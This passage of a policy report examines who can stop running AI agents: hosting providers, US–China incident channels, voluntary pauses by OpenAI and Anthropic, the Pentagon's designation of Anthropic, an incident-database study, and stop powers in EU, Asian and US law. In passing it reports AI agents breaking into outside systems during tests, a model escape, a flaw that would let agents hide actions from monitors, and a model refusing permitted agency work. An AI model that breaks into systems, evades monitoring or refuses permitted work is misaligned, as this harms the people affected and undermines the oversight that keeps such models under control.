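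Displacement should also set back an agent's operator more than it set back the booters. A booter that reopens offers the same attacks as before, but a customer who loses a closed model moves to a weaker one and, if he wants the best open model, has to find dozens of expensive chips. However, Anthropic found the 2025 espionage group in its own traffic. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no model provider would have seen its requests. Closing an account can therefore replace a visible danger with a weaker but less visible one. In a few cases, it may be better to watch an account briefly before closing it.

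Hosts' power to halt agents is weaker because some agents are out of their reach, but it is still useful. It should work well against careless deployers, who have no reason to leave a host that pauses their faulty agent, and reasonably well against criminals with little money. It offers little protection against a state, so a government that expects state attacks has to rely mainly on the defences of the likely targets.

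### Cooperation between states

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point in November 2026, saying that AI systems can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction or operate fully autonomously, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. She heads the Georgetown centre whose researchers warned about the collateral damage of kill switches. She supports emergency shutdowns at several layers, but thinks they can solve the problem "maybe to some extent, but not completely".

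Heim and colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2024, writing that the success of their scheme for cloud providers depended on many countries adopting it, since AI activity could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They also warned that such oversight might make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments.

*From Compute to Coercion* proposes a common standard based on states' existing duty of due diligence in international law. Where it applies, this duty requires states to take reasonable steps against harm to other states. Under the proposal, states would meet it by regulating companies that supply computing power, for example by requiring them to identify customers, preserve records and suspend access in defined cases. A provider's duties would grow with the severity of the risk and the provider's control over the infrastructure.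 This would give a victim state a legal argument against a government that ignored a dangerous host, though the argument alone would not stop the agent.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a narrower agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), the White House's announcement didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries were still setting up the channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Bessent also expected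 them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a channel to work, both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would call for a warning under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

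The two governments have so far promised only to communicate, not to stop an agent at the other's request. If an agent on a server in Shanghai shut down a hospital in Ohio, American officials could use the channel to tell their Chinese counterparts which server to look for. Chinese officials would then decide whether to have the host stop the agent.

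## Whether to leave the decision to the providers

If that server were in Ohio instead of Shanghai, American officials would not need China's help, but someone, usually the hosting company, would still have to decide whether to stop the agent. The company's contract with the customer allows it to act but does not require it to, so the company is free to choose unless a law limits that choice. There are reasonable arguments for leaving the decision to the company.

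### Why companies may decide better than officials

A host has most of what it needs to decide well. It holds the records of what an agent has asked for, employs people who understand the model, and can shut the agent down. Anthropic found the espionage group of 2025 in its own traffic, which government agencies do not normally see. A host can also cut off a customer in Brazil without asking the Brazilian government. Officials know less and act more slowly. In June 2026 they needed more than an hour to reach Anthropic's chief executive by telephone, and they acted on a report about a model that was three days old.

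OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped their own work when it looked dangerous, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The table combines OpenAI's statement of 18 August, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

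| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs whose models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each type of work passed a safety check |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, after the September escape | 11 days, until 1 October |
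| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Until new safeguards were in place, by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |

These stops were expensive. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In April it had already frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month, and in that time it found faults in more than 10% of those in use. That freeze is better evidence of good faith than the later pauses, because Anthropic began it before newspapers had reported any of the summer's incidents.

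All of these pauses concerned training, testing and internal use, and none took a customer's agent out of service. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause. OpenAI had an argument for treating customers differently, because its own later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But a company that delays its research gives up some of its own future income, whereas halting a customer's agent interrupts another business and may lose the account. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how either company would treat a large customer whose agent looked dangerous.

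The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its public safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

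### Promises a company can withdraw

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rolled back this commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. The difficulty with such a commitment is that a developer that pauses while its competitors continue may lose its lead to less careful firms, and the world may be no safer.

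That is a serious argument, and it may be right. It also means that nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on the earlier promise. The company wrote the rule itself and changed it about five months before reporting the incidents that might have tested it.

In August, OpenAI slowed down after finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training but said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of roles and adds that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Each company judged its own case, and a coming share sale could push that judgement either way, since delaying a model reduces revenue but another incident like the one involving Hugging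 Face would frighten investors.

Anthropic, one of the two companies with the best record of voluntary pauses, wants more than individual restraint, at least for the development of new models. Its August statement distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the whole field. Anthropic says that pacing the whole field "requires coordination between government and industry" and should be open to verification.

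### When the provider's losses differ from everyone else's

Even a careful and well-informed provider can choose badly if it counts only its own losses. The table gives two invented cases. In both, there is a 2% chance of harm if the agent or model keeps running, and stopping it eliminates that chance. "Everyone" means the provider, its users and outsiders together.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
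| Harm to the provider, if it happens | $20m | $400m |
| Harm to outsiders, if it happens | $500m | $100m |
| Cost of stopping to the provider | $5m | $5m |
| Cost of stopping to users | $3m | $60m |
| Provider's expected loss if it carries on | $0.4m | $8m |
| Everyone's expected loss if it carries on | $10.4m | $10m |
| Everyone's cost if it stops | $8m | $65m |
| What the provider does | Carries on | Stops |
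| What would be better for everyone | Stopping | Carrying on |

In case A, stopping would cost the provider $5m, but its expected loss from carrying on is only $0.4m (2% of $20m), so it carries on. The expected loss to everyone together is $10.4m, so stopping would be worth its total cost of $8m. In case B, the provider expects to lose $8m if it carries on, so it stops at a cost of $5m. Its users then lose $60m to prevent an expected loss of $10m.

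The provider and everyone as a whole would want a stop at very different chances of harm. In case A, the provider would wait until the chance exceeded 25% ($5m out of $20m), though a stop is worthwhile for everyone from about 1.5%. In case B, the provider would stop at anything over 1.25%, though a stop isn't worth its full cost until the chance reaches 13%. Better monitoring would not close either gap, because the provider already knows the odds in both cases.

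Making the provider pay for outsiders' losses would correct case A, because the provider would then expect to lose $10.4m by carrying on. It would make case B slightly worse by adding to the provider's fear of harm. That provider would hesitate to halt only if it bore a share of its users' losses.

Real situations resemble case A when the harm falls on strangers who had no part in the decision to run the agent. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations could not have asked for the tests to stop because they did not know about them. Case B is more likely when the danger is widely known and the customers are small. Suppose the wholesaler with 40 workflows pays its model provider £2,000 a month. A day's suspension costs the provider about £67 in fees, while the wholesaler has 4,000 agent sessions to handle by hand. The provider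 has little financial reason to spend an hour finding out whether the alarm was false. It would have a strong financial reason to check for a customer paying £2 million a month, but it might also be slow to act if that customer's agent was dangerous. Nobody has published figures on whether providers treat large and small customers differently, but they have a financial incentive to do so.

### Customers with nowhere to appeal

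For models of Astra's class, OpenAI's monitors automatically halt a customer's agent if its activity may be unauthorised. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

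The shop's refund agent uses the API, so a false alarm could stop it after it pays a refund but before it records the payment, without anyone at the shop having a chance to explain. OpenAI promises to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but its announcement describes no way for an API customer to contest a stop and includes no deadline for an answer.

A customer can go to court, but courts take time, and a shop that has lost its refund agent needs an answer in days. Perez recounts the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's pages with an automated program. LinkedIn blocked the program. hiQ won a temporary order against the block, and an appeals court upheld the order twice. More than five years after the dispute began, a lower court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban, and hiQ agreed to stop for good. That case concerned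 access to a website rather than hosting, but Perez expects disputes over blocked AI agents to start from the same legal doctrines.

Being able to appeal a ban matters more when there are fewer providers. If ten companies offered equally good models, a customer wrongly banned by one could move to another. If only two do, and each refuses customers the other has banned, one mistaken flag can shut a business out of the best models. But concentration also makes hosts useful for public safety, since an official who wants an agent stopped has only a few companies to call. A market with hundreds of small hosts would protect customers from arbitrary bans, but it would also let fraudsters move to a new host after each ban.

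### Cut-offs with political consequences

Cutting off a customer can be a political decision even when the company doesn't want it to be. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company acted under its own terms rather than on a government's order. This is both an argument for private control and a warning about it, because the customer was itself part of a state and no regulator was about to intervene. But the same discretion allows a company to take the opposite side. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives the example of SpaceX, which controlled the Starlink satellite service, set its terms, and limited Ukraine's use of it without any order from Washington.

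Governments can also act through a private provider's power to cut off service. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in response to the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In 2025, reports said that Khan had lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not the company, had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

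If that reporting is accurate, the court disconnected Khan's email, Microsoft made the threat, and the US government created the reason for it. Each could blame another. An agent has the same weakness on a larger scale, since it may depend on one company for its model and another for its server.

Sometimes the threat of a cut-off is enough to make a firm give in. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. Chavez reports that the next day MBaer, which faced losing access to dollars, dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never made the measure final. A firm that depended on one American model for its daily work might also be unable to wait for a court to decide whether a cut-off was lawful.

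Pressure on the provider can be even less visible. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, although it objected. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements between OpenAI and the federal AI testing centre. When a company gives in to a request, there may be no order for a court to review, and the public may mistake a government decision for a commercial one. This is one reason "private control" is a misleading description of the present arrangement.

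Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June that she wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The Commission has proposed a law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez doubts that European ownership would solve the problem, because a European service may still run on American chips, software or models.

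American providers have tried to reassure their foreign customers. AWS runs a separate European cloud with staff who live in the EU. Microsoft promises to fight orders that would suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop those operations. Chavez thinks such arrangements can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but can't prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides the contract. A French hospital whose agents run on an American model therefore depends on American foreign policy as well as the provider's judgement.

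### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the cases above, a customer lost a service or feared losing it. The US military objected to something less drastic, a provider keeping some control over what its model would do. The Defense Department, now the Department of War, first used Claude to support military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic did not want its models used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones and refused to back down.

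The government's response went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these measures and calls the record the government produced to justify them "slim."

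Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. In August the California court held the designation under one statute unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rulings can stand together. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that the second statute doesn't require one. The dissenting judge thought it did.

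The majority's reasoning bears on who should control a deployed model. Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing things the company wants to prevent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might use its control over the design to block work the contract allowed (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but they held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why.

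Steptoe describes two pieces of evidence behind that fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Neither involved Anthropic switching off a system during an operation. The court had to decide only whether the department's concern was reasonable, and it gave the department the benefit of the doubt on national security.

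A commander can't plan operations around a system that its supplier may restrict during a battle, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide which operations go ahead. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. But a supplier's refusal can restrain a government that wants to use AI for surveillance of its own people, and a government that can blacklist suppliers for refusing will meet fewer refusals. The court considered Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon because it could restrict a customer, which is the same power that lets a host stop a fraudster's agent.

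The practical effect is narrower than the original ban. Anthropic cannot supply the department, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for it, but they may use it in other work and other agencies may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request in November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings interpret laws about government purchasing, so even a final decision will not settle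 who may halt an agent that works for a private customer.

### What Perez found in 1,213 incidents

The cases so far are conspicuous, so they may be unusual. Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He took a snapshot of 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026, used 80 to develop his questions, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400. Neither model had access to the other's answers. For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Where they disagreed, Perez applied rules he had set before resolving the full collection. He excluded 187 incidents where AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

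In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision, such as withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical device inside the system | 32 | 13% |

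Companies have made slightly more stops than the state, with 110 from private decisions and provider cut-offs and 99 from public orders, though neither has made many. Many of the best-known public stops came in fields that already had a regulator. For example, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two crashes.

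Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. He found that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, either nobody had built the technology to stop it, or nobody had the legal authority to use or require a means that existed. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these, or 80%. His typical example is COMPAS, a program that estimated whether defendants would reoffend. American courts went on using it for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution had the job of suspending it.

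The result is the opposite for agents. Perez counts a system as an agent if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision.

| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

This is weak evidence that new legal powers would do little about software agents. Of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A car that fails to see a lorry needs better sensors, which no order to a hosting provider could supply. But when an agent calls a hosted model, the provider can already refuse the next call. Six incidents are too few to show what is usually missing for software agents.

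The headline finding also depends heavily on one choice. Perez classed the spread of AI-generated content on platforms, such as fake videos, as a legal gap because the law imposes no adequate duty to remove it. He also notes in his coding rules that no one can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher might call many of these gaps technical. Putting technical gaps in the majority would require reclassifying 191 of the 506 cases. Perez has no figure for how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. On the broader question of whether a stop was feasible, they agreed in 60% of cases. That scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though this measure runs low when most cases fall into one category.

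The models can also be wrong when they agree. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which they had agreed, and changed the result for five. He also warns that the database contains only reported incidents. A provider that quietly halts an agent before it does damage will rarely appear there, so the real share of dangerous systems that someone stops is probably higher than 20%. His definition also lowers the figure, because it doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop.

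For public regulation, the 340 unused stops may matter as much as the 506 missing powers. They show that someone can have the means and the right to stop a harmful system and still leave it running, whether out of self-interest, ignorance or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. Giving an agency the power to order stops would help only if the agency used it. Perez's figures can't show whether it would, or whether it would pick the right systems, because a catalogue of harm done by AI includes few cases of someone stopping a harmless agent by mistake. The figures therefore provide a lot of evidence about case A but almost none about case B.

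The July attack came after Perez's snapshot and fits neither of the gaps he identified. For more than a week, OpenAI had the technology and authority to stop its agents but did not know what they were doing. An official with the power to order a stop would have known even less, and could not have named the agents to stop until OpenAI had traced them.

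## What public authorities can already order

Officials have few legal powers written specifically for stopping AI agents, even when they know which agents to stop. Perez found seven binding stop requirements among 40 AI governance instruments. They are of three kinds: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private company's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in a means of stopping. The seven appear in the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

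The figure of seven out of 40 understates how common binding stop requirements are in law. The 40 instruments include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, and 12 international texts, technical standards and company policies, few of which are binding. Of the other 15, all national or regional, nearly half have a binding stop requirement.

The bigger problem is that only three of the seven instruments can be used to stop a running AI system: the AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's law. The other four are used to end a service, a licence or a breach of the rules.

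Perez also left out some powers that matter for hosted agents. He did not count measures that suspend one user and leave the service running for everyone else, although closing one account is the easiest step for a hosting provider. He excluded general criminal law and laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule that requires the state to suspend or restrict an unsafe automated vehicle. As of July 2026, several countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Australia, had no binding AI statute for him to count.

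### The European Union

The AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as lifts. An agent that sorts job applications would normally count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably would not, so most of these duties would not apply to it.

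Article 14(4)(e) requires the seller of the job-application agent to build in a stop button or something similar. The employer's staff can then halt the agent, but no public authority may use the button. Under Article 26(5), the employer must suspend its use of the agent if it has reason to think that the agent may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the seller or distributor and the authorities. Perez points out that the seller writes those instructions and that the employer gets no independent means of finding the danger.

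National authorities instead have power over the market. If an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act, Article 79 lets them require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority must act itself. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act, and Article 83 covers formal faults such as missing documents. A recall can apply to an agent already in use, because the Act defines recall to include disabling a system. A three-week deadline might be tolerable for a biased recruitment agent, but it is too slow to stop one that is breaking into a network.

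The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a separate power over *general-purpose models*, which can serve many different applications. Under Article 93(1)(c), it may require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The Act calls this a "request", but a company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Only some of these provisions apply at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed the main high-risk duties.

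| AI Act provision | Who can act | What stops | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e), built-in stop | The deployer's staff | The running system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Article 26(5), duty to suspend | The deployer | Its own use of the system | Same dates |
| Articles 79 to 83, market powers | A national authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Sale of the system, or its use through a recall | Since 2 August 2026, but limited by the postponement |
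| Article 93(1)(c), power over models | The Commission | The model's availability in the EU | Since 2 August 2026 |

High-risk systems that are already in service on the later dates will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. An employer could install a job-application agent in November 2027, keep its design unchanged, and never have to give it a stop button. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

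The delay also weakens the market powers that are formally in force. Article 79 depends on a company having broken a rule, and the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Companies must already avoid banned practices such as social scoring and tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but an agent can do serious damage without breaking either rule.

The Commission's power over models has no such gap. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that this power took effect on 2 August. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The first formal step was a much milder one on 24 August, when the Commission's AI Office sent requests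 for information to model providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

It is unclear how quickly the Commission could order a withdrawal or how confident it would be in its evidence. Its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Withdrawal also applies to a whole model, so using it to stop a single agent would remove the model for every customer in the EU. The power to "restrict" a model might allow something narrower, but Article 93 has no procedure for identifying one dangerous account.

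The AI Office also has market powers. According to the European Parliament, it has sole authority over AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Digital Policy Alert dates this authority to 2 August as well. The AI Office would normally oversee a coding agent such as Claude Code, which Anthropic built on its own model. A national authority would still oversee the shop's refund agent, because the shop built it on another company's model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and some used by financial institutions.

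The AI Office can order a company to explain its AI system and to keep relevant data, which could include logs that a model provider would otherwise delete. But the procedure suits an investigation better than an emergency. Before deciding that a company has broken the Act, the Office must send it preliminary findings. The Office also has up to four months to reply to a national authority's request to step in.

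#### Whether the AI Act binds a cloud provider

The Act does not bind a company merely for renting out the server on which an agent runs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that the scope clause begins with companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act binds Amazon, Google and Microsoft when they sell such products, but that does not make them answerable for every agent on their servers. In his survey, Perez found no instrument in force that names the servers, chips or power supply as a place to stop an AI system.

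Article 25(4) comes closest, by requiring the seller of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty. Even if cloud hosting counts as one of these services, Article 25(4) does not cover what the seller and the cloud provider owe each other when someone has to stop the system.

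Under another part of Article 25, the company with the duty to act may not be the one able to do so. A recruitment firm that sells the job-application agent under its own name normally takes over the original seller's duties. The original company may still run the model, but it then owes the recruitment firm information and technical help in meeting the Act's requirements and does not have to stop the agent at the firm's request.

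### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea and Vietnam have powers closer to an emergency stop. China's powers mainly target services that produce or spread forbidden content. The table follows Perez's reading of the four main texts, most of them in English translation.

| Rule | Who may order a stop | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system |
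| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The competent state agency | After a serious incident, when necessary | The system |
| China, 2023 measures on generative AI | The relevant regulators | If the provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | The service |
| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI services | The relevant regulators, chiefly those for cybersecurity | If the provider refuses to correct a breach | The service |

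Korea's clause dates from 2020 and is the only one in the survey designed for imminent physical danger. An agency head may ask a developer, user or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency does not have to prove first that anyone broke a rule. On paper, this makes the clause better suited to a fast-moving agent than Article 79 of the AI Act.

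An official might ask for a shutdown that nobody has prepared. The science minister may recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, but cannot require it under the same article. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no institution dedicated to it, could handle a real emergency. If a hospital, a bank and a power company all reported attacks by the same agent, three agencies could ask three different companies to stop it, and none would be responsible for checking that it had stopped.

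Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not solve this. It lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to carry one out.

Vietnam divides the work more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. The state agency can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national instrument he examined.

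But the authority can use its ordinary power under Article 12 only after an incident. A transitional rule allows earlier action against systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026. These systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority can have a system suspended if it determines that it poses a risk of serious harm. This preventive power ends with the compliance period, although the need for it seems likely to grow if agents are becoming more capable.

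China's 2023 measures require providers of generative AI services to stop generating and transmitting any illegal content they discover. Providers may warn, restrict or suspend customers who use the service for unlawful purposes. A technical document used to assess these services sets the threshold for suspension at three unlawful inputs in a row or five in a day. An agent could send five in seconds, while a person might take an afternoon. The rule would therefore help a provider catch a hostile agent early, but it could also cut off a harmless one after a small programming error.

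A regulator's order to suspend the whole service usually comes much later, after warnings, published criticism and a deadline for correction. Several departments share enforcement under different laws. The state internet authority can have other bodies take technical measures against services from outside mainland China, which may be the only practical option in those cases.

The 2026 measures, in force since 15 July, cover AI services that interact with people in a human-like way. They are more likely to cover a companion app than the wholesaler's stock agent. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop its service and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other binding rule on what to preserve during a stop. The measures also require providers to notify users before ending a service.

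### US sanctions and export controls

The most dramatic stop so far came under American law, through powers that Congress did not write for AI safety. Chavez describes two such powers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can sanction a person or organisation, and American companies must then stop doing business with them. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of American technology to a named party, a destination, a use or a category of user. A hosting provider must cut off any access that these restrictions cover.

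Sanctions bind a company that only rents out servers as firmly as one that runs a model, which is an advantage over the EU's AI Act. Both powers can also work fast. When the government first used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market, in June 2026, it took only hours.

Export controls and sanctions, however, select their targets in ways that don't suit safety. A wholesaler's nationality has no bearing on whether its stock agent is ordering too many kettles. An American in Ohio could use an agent to attack a company in Texas without exporting anything. Sanctions need a named target, but the victim of an attack may know only the attacker's network address. The Commerce Department can also restrict particular uses of technology, which seems closer to what safety requires, but only when the technology is supplied across a border or to a foreigner.

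Officials face few procedural requirements. Perez notes that the government has not published the June directive or stated its legal basis. Existing export rules allow officials to revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Officials can also choose to soften a restriction. They let American users of the Russian security company Kaspersky receive updates for a time after a ban, and licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running. Chavez regards both decisions as discretionary rather than based on a clear rule, so a hospital that depends on an AI model could not count on similar treatment.

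Anthropic's terms, quoted in an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses, say that the company may suspend a service that the law prohibits and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. An innocent business affected by a broad order would therefore have little chance of recovering its losses from Anthropic.

British ministers have a similar tool in the Export Control Act 2002. It does not mention AI, but its rules on technology with both civilian and military uses could cover an AI model. According to the Mondaq article, these rules would not directly stop a British company from using British technology in Britain. The article calls governments' grounds for ordering shutdowns "muddled and fragmented", which is a fair description of the British and American positions.

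### Executive Order 14,409 and the state reporting laws

A week before the June directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on AI innovation and security. It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the government cannot use the arrangement to make a developer wait for approval.

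The order is also no help once an agent is running. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter some of them, but prosecution comes after the attack. Perez names five senior officials who have AI security tasks under the order, none of whom is in charge of the others. The commerce secretary, whose department issued the June directive, is not one of the five. The voluntary accord that the White House and six companies signed in September also has no provision for halting an AI system.

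California and New York have focused on learning about dangerous models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, within 24 hours.

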